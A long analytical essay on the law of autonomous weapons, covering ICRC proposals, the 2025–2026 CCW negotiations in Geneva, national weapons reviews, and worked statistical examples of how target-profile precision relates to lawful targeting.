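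The American findings are not public, so much of this account depends on unnamed officials. The members of Congress complained that the Pentagon had neither acknowledged responsibility nor released its investigation. A week later, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon meant to withhold the report until after the November elections.

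No public evidence establishes that AI helped select the school, but its involvement has not been ruled out. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blame the human analysts behind the target lists. The Decoder reports that the language model Claude, working in Project Maven's targeting platform, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Amnesty International USA has complained of a lack of information about whether AI influenced the decision.

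Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since it could have compared old and new satellite images or searched the internet. That is plausible for software asked to look for changes, but software that ranks the entries in a target database would keep the wrong label.

Old labels also do more harm as target lists grow. If one site in 500 stops being a military objective each year, about 2% of entries unchecked for ten years will be wrong. A list of 1,000 such entries would include about 20 sites that were no longer lawful targets, and accurate missiles would still hit them.

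### Military by nature or by use

The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military objectives by nature from those that become military objectives only in particular circumstances, because of their location, purpose or use. The first group generally includes weapons, military radars, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. In the second group, a hill may qualify by its location, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it.

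One of the ICRC's examples is a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle contributes to military action only while the army uses it this way. Suppose a bus carries soldiers for six hours a day and civilians for the other 18. A weapon that always recognised this bus but struck at a random moment would hit a lawful target a quarter of the time. If the bus stood empty overnight before carrying soldiers the next morning, it might qualify as a lawful target by purpose, but an attacker would have to know the enemy's plans to establish this.

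In another example, enemy soldiers have taken over utility trucks in an area where civilians are fleeing in trucks of a similar shape. The weapon could mistake one kind of truck for the other even if no vehicle's status changes. Better sensors might help if they could detect a mounted gun or soldiers in the back, but not if both kinds of truck have covered loads.

Knowing an object's present use is not always enough to judge whether attacking it is lawful. The ICTY committee also considered NATO's bombing of Serbian state television in Belgrade, which killed 16 people in April 1999. It thought the attack was legally acceptable insofar as it aimed to disrupt a military communications network, but more debatable if the only aim was to stop propaganda. A picture of the building could not show whether it was relaying military messages or how much the army would lose without it.

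The ICRC wants a treaty that would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. Its main reason is that the status of these objects is stable, so commanders can more safely judge possible strikes in advance. These objects are also usually easier to tell from civilian ones. For example, a weapon that searches for the sound, shape and movement of a particular type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship.

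The ICRC adds that the limit would match current practice. Sari agrees that armed forces have so far used these systems mainly against objectives that are military by nature, such as missiles and military aircraft, but expects machine learning to extend them to more kinds of target. If that happens, the limit would restrict armed forces more than it would today.

### Whether a tank is always a lawful target

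An object that is military by nature contributes to military action, but it is a military objective only if destroying it would also offer a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC accepts that an object stops being a military objective when its destruction no longer offers that advantage, and it describes the contribution of objects that are military by nature as "less variable" rather than constant.

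A working tank in reserve should pass easily, even far from the front, because destroying it leaves the enemy with one fewer for the next battle. A burnt-out tank does not pass, and an engineless tank in a storage yard is a closer case. The ICTY committee quotes an ICRC commentary that excludes attacks offering only "potential or indeterminate advantages". The answer might depend on whether the enemy could repair the tank within weeks or had been taking it apart for years.

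Fighting changes the proportion of matches that are still worth attacking. If an area starts with 100 working tanks and the attacker destroys 40, a weapon that recognises tanks only by shape will still find 100 matches, but only 60 will be worth attacking. A heat sensor would help rule out cold wrecks, but a burning wreck might look like a tank with its engine running.

Most mistakes of this kind waste a munition and harm nobody. Some could harm scrap collectors working on a wreck, or a crew climbing out to surrender, whom the law protects whatever the status of their tank. Even so, an outdated judgment about a tank is much less likely to kill civilians than one about a bus. That is a good reason for the ICRC's limit, although the limit cannot guarantee that every tank will be a lawful target.

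### What the limit would exclude

Under the ICRC's proposal, an army could not send an autonomous weapon to search for requisitioned lorries, command posts in ordinary houses, or bridges the enemy was about to use. The army could still attack them by other means, with a person choosing each target.

The limit would affect some wars much more than others. An army fighting a group that moves in ordinary pick-up trucks could hardly use autonomous weapons on land, whereas the group could lawfully use them against the army's tanks. Although governments may consider this unfair, a target profile is least able to tell fighters from civilians when both drive the same vehicles.

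Converted civilian equipment will make it hard to separate objects that are military by nature from those that are military only by use. The ICRC counts weapons as military by nature, so a shop-bought drone carrying a grenade presumably qualifies. The same model filming troops for enemy artillery seems to qualify only by use, and a journalist's drone not at all. All three may look alike on radar, and an air-defence crew may want an automatic system to attack the first two. A treaty would need to define "nature" precisely enough to settle whether the system may do so.

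The proposal would not have prevented the attack in Belgrade or, on the published evidence, the one in Minab, because people chose those buildings as fixed targets. The ICRC's paper also does not cover decision-support systems. Fixed targets like these call for current records and independent checks, whatever weapon is used.

### How accuracy can stay the same while lawfulness falls

Many test sets label objects by type, so they cannot show a change in legal status. Suppose a system is built to detect one model of lorry that the enemy army uses. Among 1,000 vehicles, 100 are of that model. The system flags 90 of them and wrongly flags nine of the other 900, all civilian. Its recall is 90%, its precision is 91%, and it classifies 98% of the vehicles correctly.

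Now suppose that civilians begin to flee in lorries of the same model and that only lorries carrying soldiers are lawful targets. There are still 100 lorries in total, and the sensor cannot distinguish those carrying soldiers from the rest.

| Lorries of this model that carry soldiers | Precision by type | Lawful targets among 99 flags | Share of flags that are lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 91% | 90 | 91% |
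| 90 of 100 | 91% | 81 | 82% |
| 50 of 100 | 91% | 45 | 45% |
| 10 of 100 | 91% | 9 | 9% |

Repeating the test in each of these situations would give the same recall, precision and accuracy, and a drift detector would raise no alarm. The share of flags that are lawful is the precision by type multiplied by the share of lorries that carry soldiers, and the test measures only the precision.

Raising the threshold would not help, because it would remove the same proportion of lorries carrying soldiers as of lorries carrying families. In the last row, even a system that recognised this model of lorry perfectly would be right only 10% of the time.

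To measure what the law requires, a tester would have to label each lorry by its use at a recorded time. A commander could also have observers check 100 randomly chosen lorries of this model in the area. If 50 carried soldiers, the true share would probably be between 40% and 60%. That estimate might be out of date by the next morning if the fighting reached another village overnight. If a vehicle moves between military and civilian use, somebody has to check it again shortly before the strike. The ICRC cites a study group of international lawyers who say of objects in general that attackers must "continually validate the nature of a proposed target".

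## Proposed rules in Geneva and national weapons reviews

The ICRC's limit on targets nearly entered an international text. A draft under discussion in Geneva in December 2025 would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", but that clause was no longer in the text by July 2026. The remaining clauses cover prohibited weapons, testing, area and duration. Officials who review new weapons could use them as a checklist, but few of the clauses would help them decide whether a target profile is specific enough.

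### Prohibitions that mostly restate the law

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Its Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The report is not a treaty, and Türkiye accepted it on the understanding that it creates no new obligations.

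The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate" or otherwise "incapable of being used in compliance" with the law. Rule 71 already bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so the draft gives no new guidance to an official who is unsure whether a broad target profile makes a weapon indiscriminate. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) similarly objects that the opening prohibitions largely repeat existing law.

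Another, more useful prohibition bars the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". A successful desert trial would therefore not justify using the weapon in a town, which agrees with the better reading of the Orkan judgment. The clause does not specify how much error is too much. A commander who expects one false match per 1,000 civilian vehicles has anticipated the weapon's effects quite well, but may not have limited them enough.

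The December draft also had a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed it. According to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

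### Which weapons the rules would cover

The negotiators also argued about the word "specific" when defining which weapons the rules would cover. The December draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person has set the target's parameters. A later version excludes a system when people have determined the specific target or group of targets.

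The delegations disagreed about where to put the word "specific". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh argued for "a group of specific targets", which would require a person to have determined every member of the group. It feared that "a specific group of targets" would let a system pick individuals from a broad category. Panama, Colombia and the ICRC agreed with Bangladesh, but Spain opposed moving the word.

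In den Bosch dealt with the problem by recording an understanding before the text was adopted without a vote. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the phrase means a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation". The rules still apply to a system that chooses its targets from a category or class. They would therefore cover a Harpy searching for any radar in its library, but probably not a SPICE-250 whose pilot has assigned it a target.

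This distinguishes a chosen target from a described class of targets, but it does not make attacks on a class unlawful. The US Defense Department makes a similar distinction in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

Ireland called the exclusion a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. At 60 km/h, the lorry in the SPICE-250 example could be anywhere within about 79 square kilometres after five minutes and 314 after ten. If there is one civilian lorry of the same model per ten square kilometres, the number that the bomb could confuse with its target rises from about eight to 31. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances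 of the attack, which would partly meet this objection.

In den Bosch also said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of doing", not on its purpose. That is hard to reconcile with an exclusion that depends on what people decided before a particular attack. If Rafael gave the SPICE-250 the ability to choose a secondary target, the bomb would have that ability even on missions where the pilot had allocated every target. On In den Bosch's account, the rules would probably apply to those missions, but the wording of the exclusion suggests they would not.

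### Limits on time and area, without a tolerance

Under the December draft, states should ensure that people can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects by limiting, among other things, "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". These limits are sensible because the risk of a mistaken strike grows with the number of civilian objects the weapon examines.

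Suppose 200 civilian vehicles pass through a search area every hour and the target profile wrongly matches one in 1,000. The chance of at least one wrongful match is about 18% in the first hour and 80% over eight hours. A commander who would accept a 5% chance could leave the weapon active for about 15 minutes, or half that time if the search area were twice as large and had twice the traffic. A cap on engagements would limit how many mistakes the weapon could make before somebody checked it.

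The draft contains no such tolerance, so one army could limit this weapon to 15 minutes and another to eight hours, and both could say they had followed the text. It makes sense not to write a single number into a treaty, because one false match in 1,000 may be harmless at sea but intolerable in a city, just as 200 metres meant different things for guns at different ranges. But the drafters could have required each state to set its own tolerance before testing and show that the weapon met it.

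The text on reliability became stronger and then, in one respect, weaker. The December draft calls for testing that includes realistic simulations. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July version calls for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for selection functions that are "adequately predictable and reliable". Varied testing matters because a system can perform well in familiar terrain and badly elsewhere, as Shaya's network did when recognising vehicles. In September, however, In den Bosch replaced a requirement for understanding with one that a weapon's use and effects "can be understood", because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. The new wording is weaker because engineers could eventually understand most software with enough testing, but a commander needs that testing to have been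 done before the attack.

### Blind firing

The ICRC proposes a more demanding standard, under which a treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Because the user does not choose the individual target, they can direct the weapon at military objectives only if they know what will trigger it and what is in the area. Without that knowledge, the user is doing what the ICRC calls "blind firing", even if every strike happens to hit a tank.

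The ICRC applies the argument at two stages. If nobody could predict or explain the system's behaviour in normal use, it regards the weapon as indiscriminate by nature. If the weapon is predictable in some settings but its user cannot anticipate its effects in the setting of a particular attack, it regards that attack as indiscriminate. The ICRC is most concerned about opaque machine learning, software that changes after activation, and swarms whose members interact in unexpected ways. It doubts that a commander could direct a swarm whose behaviour engineers can describe only with probability distributions.

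That last point, if it is an objection to probabilities as such, would rule out ordinary artillery as well as the swarm. Armies have always relied on probability distributions. A gunner can predict how a large number of shells will scatter, but not where the next one will land. Predictability is a matter of degree and depends on the setting. A radar seeker may be highly predictable over the open sea and much less so near an airport whose radars nobody has recorded.

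The ICRC can reply that a classifier's errors, unlike a gun's dispersion, can change from one battlefield to the next. This justifies demanding more evidence about software, but it does not show that the evidence can never be sufficient. If engineers have tested a closed system on thousands of vehicles like those in the area, they may be able to predict its false-positive rate well even if they cannot explain any single decision.

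Understanding how a weapon works is still valuable when testing has gaps. Someone who knows that a mine reacts to weight can predict, without a test, that a cow will set it off. An engineer may not know whether a network that has learned its own features recognises a tank or the sand around it. But being able to explain and predict what a weapon will do is not enough to make it lawful. A mine is one of the easiest weapons to explain, but its trigger cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

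The proposed rule therefore depends mostly on what "sufficiently" means. For the use of a weapon, the ICRC takes it to mean enough for the user to be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. It also names things the user must understand, such as how the sensors work, how darkness or weather affects them, and how the system responds to deception. It compares this with laser-guided bombs, whose users need to know that smoke can block the laser.

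The ICRC gives a more practical test in one of its examples, where it considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates the weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it. An official could apply this test by asking the manufacturer which civilian objects match the profile and how often each one does. An empty list would mean little unless the engineers had tested the profile against the vehicles found where the army expects to fight.

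### The ban on profiles of people

The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The terms presence, proximity and contact come from the ban on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC's proposal would be one of the easiest rules to apply, because an official could often do so by reading the target profile, without measuring any error rate.

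The ICRC's main reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds and that the signs of change depend on context. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may produce sensor data similar to that of a soldier preparing to shoulder a weapon. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because states including Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC argues that an army that released a swarm unable to recognise surrender or serious wounds might also violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

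Using such weapons only where everyone is an enemy fighter, such as in a trench far from any village, would remove most of the danger to civilians, but not to soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. A stronger defense of the weapons is that frightened human soldiers also miss signs that someone is wounded or surrendering. Testing whether software does better would require realistic examples of surrender in all its forms, and armies have far fewer recordings of surrendering soldiers than of tanks.

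The July draft contained neither this ban nor the limit to objects that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked the group to add both. The ICRC counted the December clause on "military objects" as an earlier version of that limit, although that clause lacked the words "by nature". The limit would make it easy to reject a profile for pick-up trucks, but an official would still need test results to establish that a profile for tanks excludes bulldozers.

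### Halting AI target recommendation

None of these proposals covers Lavender or Maven, because the Geneva text concerns weapons that select and engage targets themselves. The non-profit Article 36, which shares its name with the Protocol's article on weapons reviews, wants rules for these systems too. In its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, published before the November conference, Moyes and Albane Guyot call on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until such rules exist. They want those rules to prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for decisions about life and death, let people refuse the military use of their personal data, and make states disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results.

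Moyes and Guyot argue that hypothetical benefits to civilians should not outweigh the harm already seen in real conflicts, where they find more attacks and little human evaluation. The reports about Lavender support their concern about haste but do not show how the same army would have chosen targets without software. The "primary basis" test would be hard to apply, because an army could point to the officer who approved each name, and an investigator would have to establish whether 20 seconds of checking had made any difference. The disclosure rule seems more workable, since it would at least give investigators the records the Americans lacked after the strike that killed al-Rawi.

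### What the November conference decided

The Convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though one that understated the group's progress. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The legal news service Jurist reports that campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

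The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. Early on 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two years elaborating an international instrument. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), they chose "elaborate" because some states objected to "negotiate". States will decide whether the instrument should be binding only after experts have worked on the text in 2027 and 2028. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

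Russia had said at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States is among the other states that consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March.

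These states have a point, since the general rules already bind armed forces and can adapt to a desert or a city, while a fixed number cannot. But states can agree that a rule applies to a weapon and still disagree about what it means. The experts in Stockholm could not agree whether a class such as tanks can be a specific military objective. If each state decides this for itself, two armies could review the same weapon in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

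### What a weapons review has to establish

For now, national reviews matter more than the Geneva text. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify what evidence the review needs or require the state to publish its conclusion.

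The ICRC identifies four things on which an autonomous weapon's performance depends. Each calls for different evidence:

| What has to work | Evidence a reviewer could request | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The profile describes a military objective | Legal analysis of each target type and of civilian objects that share its features | Engine heat also fits a bus |
| The sensor measures the features accurately | Trials at different angles, in different weather, by day and night | The Air Force program's second sensor |
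| The software or fuze responds correctly | Recall, and false-positive rates for each kind of non-target | Patriot's classification of the Tornado |
| The munition hits what the system selected | Firing trials at the intended range | The Orkan's dispersion at 49 km |

A lawyer can judge the first row largely from documents, but the others require engineers. The engineers would also need an estimate of civilian traffic where the army expects to use the weapon.

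The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The January 2023 version requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further instructions. The directive's requirements on deception go further than the December draft's, but neither document sets a maximum rate of false matches.

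The senior review does not apply to certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, such as a Patriot battery guarding an air base. These systems still need an ordinary legal review and testing. The exemption is understandable because a crew can watch the system and the targets are mostly missiles, but the two aircraft lost in 2003 are a reason to test such systems among friendly and civilian traffic.

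### When a change calls for another review

A review does little good if the weapon used in battle differs from the one officials examined. The December draft therefore asks states to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during use, without human intervention. It also asks them to review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects.

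Adding a new target type would almost certainly count as a change with a significant impact. Retraining is harder to judge, because a state may not know the size of its impact until it has tested the new version. Suppose retraining triples the false-positive rate from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. On 1,000 images of civilian vehicles, testers would expect three false matches instead of one. But the old software would produce three or more by chance in about one in 12 such tests, so the result would be weak evidence of a change. With 10,000 images, they would expect 30 instead of ten, which is hard to miss. So a state that waits for proof of a significant impact before testing thoroughly may never find it.

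Moving a weapon to a new theatre does not change the weapon itself, so the clause on modifications would not apply. The draft's request for tests in different circumstances and the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate in the place of use would both be relevant. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 is clearer because it calls for a new senior review when a system's algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. These criteria can cover retraining, a new theatre and a new target type, although someone still has to decide which differences are substantial.

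States that use only the Protocol's article can achieve something similar by attaching conditions to their approval. If a reviewer approves a Harpy only for the open sea and only with a particular signal library, an army must seek another review before using it near a port or loading a new library. An approval for "air-defence radars" that specified no place or library version would give the army no reason to seek one.

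Getting the evidence may be difficult when the weapon comes from abroad. Türkiye said nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data. The December draft makes the exchange of review practices voluntary and subject to commercial secrecy. A buyer can still measure false-positive rates by testing the finished weapon. The greater risk is that the manufacturer issues an update that changes those rates without the buyer's knowledge, so the buyer should insist on notice of every update and test each one before use.

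A review that takes months could not keep up with frequent updates. Maven's developers, for example, substantially improved its identifications in little more than a week. An army could rerun an automatic test after every update and reserve the full legal review for changes to targets or theatre, or for any marked rise in false matches. It would have to keep adding new images to the test so that developers could not simply tune the software to pass it.

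## The legal tests and the statistics applied to one example

Bruun and colleagues recommend that states test the rules on autonomous weapons against specific scenarios, because many of the answers depend on context. In an invented case, we can keep the weapon the same and change only its surroundings.

An enemy army has requisitioned 20 lorries of one civilian model to carry soldiers. The attacker has an autonomous loitering weapon whose target profile describes that model. In tests, the weapon flagged 95% of lorries of that model and 1% of other vehicles. Assume that the weapon examines each vehicle once, that the attacker launches enough munitions to strike every vehicle it flags, and that all the other vehicles are civilian.

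The attacker might use the weapon at a staging area outside a village, where 20 other vehicles are parked, or on a highway with 1,980 others. Dust on the highway triples the false-positive rate. The enemy may then return five of the lorries to their owners, who drive them in the same traffic.

| Situation | Lawful targets flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
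| Staging area | 19 | 0.2 | 99% |
| Highway in clear air | 19 | 19.8 | 49% |
| Highway in dust | 19 | 59.4 | 24% |
| Highway in dust, five lorries returned | 14.25 | 64.15 | 18% |

Overall accuracy is again no guide, since it is higher on the clear highway (99%) than at the staging area (97%).

### The staging area and the highway

The weapon is identical in both places, so whether it is indiscriminate by nature depends on its normal use. The ICRC's test requires that a weapon can be used lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances, so this one passes if the army bought it for isolated military sites but fails if the army bought it for busy roads. Lawyers who think one lawful use is enough would pass it in either case.

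Activating the weapon at the staging area is probably not an indiscriminate attack. The chance that it flags at least one civilian vehicle is about 18%, which a strict reader of the ICRC's position might consider too high, but a reasonable commander could still regard the attack as directed at the lorries. On the highway, a commander who knows the test results expects to hit about 20 civilian vehicles along with 19 lorries. The weapon is 95 times as likely to flag a given lorry as a given civilian vehicle, but Article 51(4) concerns what the attack is of a nature to strike. This one would strike both kinds in about equal numbers, so it is hard to call the civilian hits incidental damage.

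A precision of 99% doesn't show that the commander did everything feasible to verify the targets. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a mistake can arise, including the choice of method and features. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. Wolf writes about decision-support systems, but the reasoning also fits an autonomous weapon. If a drone crew could confirm each lorry at the staging area within a minute and at no risk, a commander who skipped that check would have breached the duty despite the 99% precision.

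On the highway, the attacker could raise the weapon's threshold. If this lowered recall to 80% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%, the weapon would flag 16 lorries and two civilian vehicles. The attacker would miss three more lorries but spare about 18 civilian vehicles, so refusing the stricter setting would be very hard to justify under Wolf's test.

Another possibility is to require human confirmation. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) tabulates the errors that can occur when an operator and a machine must both agree to an attack. They strike a protected object only if both misjudge it, but they spare a lawful target if either one takes it for protected. If an operator approves 95% of the weapon's correct flags and 10% of its false ones, the approved targets are 18 lorries and two civilian vehicles, about as good a result as the stricter threshold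 gives. Confirmation will help less if the same blurred image misleads both the operator and the machine.

The ICRC does not accept a weapon's lack of a video link as an excuse for failing to confirm the target if another available weapon would have allowed the check.

The commander could also change the time or place. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a weapon that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. Trumbull would launch it at night, when the buses are empty, and keep it at least 500 feet from schools. These limits would save many lives, although an empty bus is still a civilian object. In the lorry example, a night curfew that left only 60 civilian vehicles on the highway would raise precision from 49% to 97%, provided the sensor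 works as well in the dark.

### Dust and returned lorries

With the curfew in force, dust would lower precision from 97% to 91%. Whether the commander is to blame depends on what was foreseeable. If dust is common at that time of year, it is a normal condition of the weapon's use, and both the legal review and the commander should have allowed for it. A freak storm that rises after launch does not make the attack indiscriminate in retrospect. But Article 57 requires an attacker to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. An operator who can see the storm and recall the weapon may therefore have to do so.

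On the dusty highway, the return of five lorries seems to matter less, since it lowers the lawful share only from 24% to 18%. The drop is small because most of the flags there were already wrong. At the staging area, the same change would cut the share from 99% to 74%.

As in the earlier case of civilians fleeing in lorries of an army model, no setting would let the crew strike the soldiers and spare the families. The crew can still direct the weapon at lawful targets when the enemy army holds every lorry of that model in the area. But if the attacker expects to use the weapon where soldiers and families drive the same model, there is a strong case that it is indiscriminate by nature for that purpose.

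Whether verification was adequate depends mainly on when somebody last checked the lorries. The ICRC holds that the attacker must keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

The legal test is what the commander could reasonably have believed before the attack. A commander who ignored a report that the enemy had returned five lorries has failed to verify, even if the weapon happens to hit only the other 15. A commander who checked an hour earlier and could not have learned of the return may have acted lawfully, even if the weapon destroys all five. An investigator who knows only that 18% of the flags were lawful cannot tell whether the commander met this test.

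### What national levels of certainty require

Sari compares several states' manuals on how sure an attacker must be. The last column is an attempt to express each standard as a minimum precision.

| State | Required level of certainty | As a minimum precision |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | More likely than not | Above 50% |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty | Well above 50%, with no figure |
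| United Kingdom | Attack barred only by substantial doubt | No clear figure |
| United States | Honest, good-faith belief, not mere speculation | None |

Only Norway's standard converts directly into a number, and the result depends on a small difference in traffic. Precision would be exactly 50% with 1,900 civilian vehicles on the highway. The example has 1,980, about 4% more, and no wartime traffic count is accurate to within 4%.

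Precision is also an average over many flags, while the rules on doubt apply to each person or object. Of the 39 vehicles flagged on the highway, the sensor might have seen 20 clearly, with a 90% chance that each was a troop lorry, and 19 poorly, with a 5% chance for each. The average would still be 49%. Under Norway's rule, the attacker could strike the first 20 but not the other 19, so the attacker should reset the weapon but would not necessarily have to abandon the mission.

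An average is even less suited to the French standard, which requires reasonable certainty about a defined object in a defined place. Staff must establish that certainty when they analyse the target and again before any engagement.

The British standard is looser than it first appears, because the United Kingdom adds that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, conclude that military factors therefore help to determine how much doubt is "substantial". A 51% chance that a vehicle is civilian must surely count as substantial doubt in ordinary circumstances, but a 10% chance might or might not.

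The American standard concerns what the commander believed and on what information. Schmitt, in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, calls the Pentagon's current approach sensible because some doubt need not always prevent an attack. The risk is that a commander who never asks for the test results can more easily believe in good faith that every flag is right. Trumbull addresses this risk by also counting information that commanders "reasonably should have" at the time. Under that version, a commander on the highway could not use ignorance of a false-positive rate printed in the weapon's manual as an excuse.

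The 99% at the staging area would probably meet all these standards, if the commander had also taken the feasible precautions, and the 49% on the highway would probably fail them all. The standards are most likely to conflict between about 50% and 90%, where none of the manuals gives much guidance.

### A level that varies with the target

Schmitt and Schauss think it is a mistake to look for a single level of certainty. They argue that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable and less when a mistake would do more harm. In their inequality, the value of the desired effect multiplied by the chance of achieving it must exceed the weight of the unintended harm multiplied by its chance.

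For the lorries, let p be the chance that a flagged vehicle is a lawful target, D the value of the intended military effect, and H the weight of the harm done by striking a civilian vehicle. Schmitt and Schauss also include the chance that the strike destroys what it hits, which cancels if it is the same for every vehicle, and a factor n for how closely the destruction is linked to the intended effect. The condition becomes

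p·n·D > (1−p)·H

and rearranging gives

p > H / (n·D + H)

If n is 1 and H equals D, the minimum is 50%, which is Norway's standard. If striking a civilian vehicle is nine times as bad as destroying a troop lorry is good, the minimum rises to 90%. The minimum also rises if destroying the target contributes less to the intended effect. For example, if the aim is to delay an enemy advance and each lorry destroyed delays it only half as much as planned, n is 0.5 and, with H equal to D, the minimum is 67%.

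The paper warns against applying its formula mechanically, since nobody can put exact values on D and H, and it sets no threshold. The formula is still useful because it shows the judgement behind a decision. An attacker who accepts the 18% probability on the dusty highway is in effect valuing the destruction of a troop lorry at more than 4.5 times the harm of striking a civilian vehicle, and should have to defend that valuation.

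It also exposes a weakness in the theory. If D is large enough, the formula permits an attack on a vehicle that is probably civilian. Proportionality allows such balancing for civilian harm that accompanies a strike on a military objective, but the ban on attacking civilians has no exception for valuable targets.

Two scholars whom Schmitt and Schauss discuss would limit the balancing in other ways. Geoffrey Corn adapts the tiers of American search law. He would require only reasonable suspicion to attack military equipment, but probable cause to attack an object normally used by civilians, such as the lorry. American courts do not require a better-than-even chance for probable cause, so the 49% might be enough under Corn's test. Adil Haque, who writes only about attacks on people, sets a minimum that no military value can override. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly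 outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be reliable enough to support a belief at all. Applied to the people in the vehicles, Haque's minimum would rule out all three highway attacks. It is the better safeguard, and it also takes into account the reliability of the evidence, which p alone does not measure. A 99% estimate based on a handful of test images may not be reliable enough to act on.

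### Which vehicles to count

Testers can change a false-positive rate without changing the weapon. If they add 18,000 bicycles to the highway's traffic and the weapon never flags one, the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the weapon still strikes the same 20 civilian vehicles. Precision stays at 49%, which is a good reason to report both measures.

Counting errors separately for each type of vehicle can reveal a danger that the average hides, as with the bulldozers that a tank-hunting system mistook for tanks. If 100 of the 1,980 civilian vehicles are lorries of other models and they account for 18 of the false flags, the weapon mistakes 18% of civilian lorries for its target but only about 0.1% of the other civilian vehicles.

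An army can also raise its measured precision by pooling missions. Ten attacks on staging areas and one on the clear highway would produce 209 correct strikes and about 22 wrong ones, a precision of 91%, although nearly all the wrong strikes would occur in one attack. The law does not specify which population to use, but because Article 51(4) applies to each attack, a separate figure for each mission is closer to the legal question than an average for the whole campaign.

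None of these rates reflects how serious each error is unless someone chooses to weight the errors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends precision where false positives have severe consequences and recall where it is important to avoid missing something. This helps in choosing a measure, but wrongly flagging a full bus still counts the same as wrongly flagging an empty van.

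### Whether the law should set a number

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that an autonomous weapon needs one anyway, because somebody must decide how closely an object has to match the target specification before the weapon attacks. If commanders and lawyers do not choose the threshold, an engineer will, perhaps without knowing what traffic the weapon will meet.

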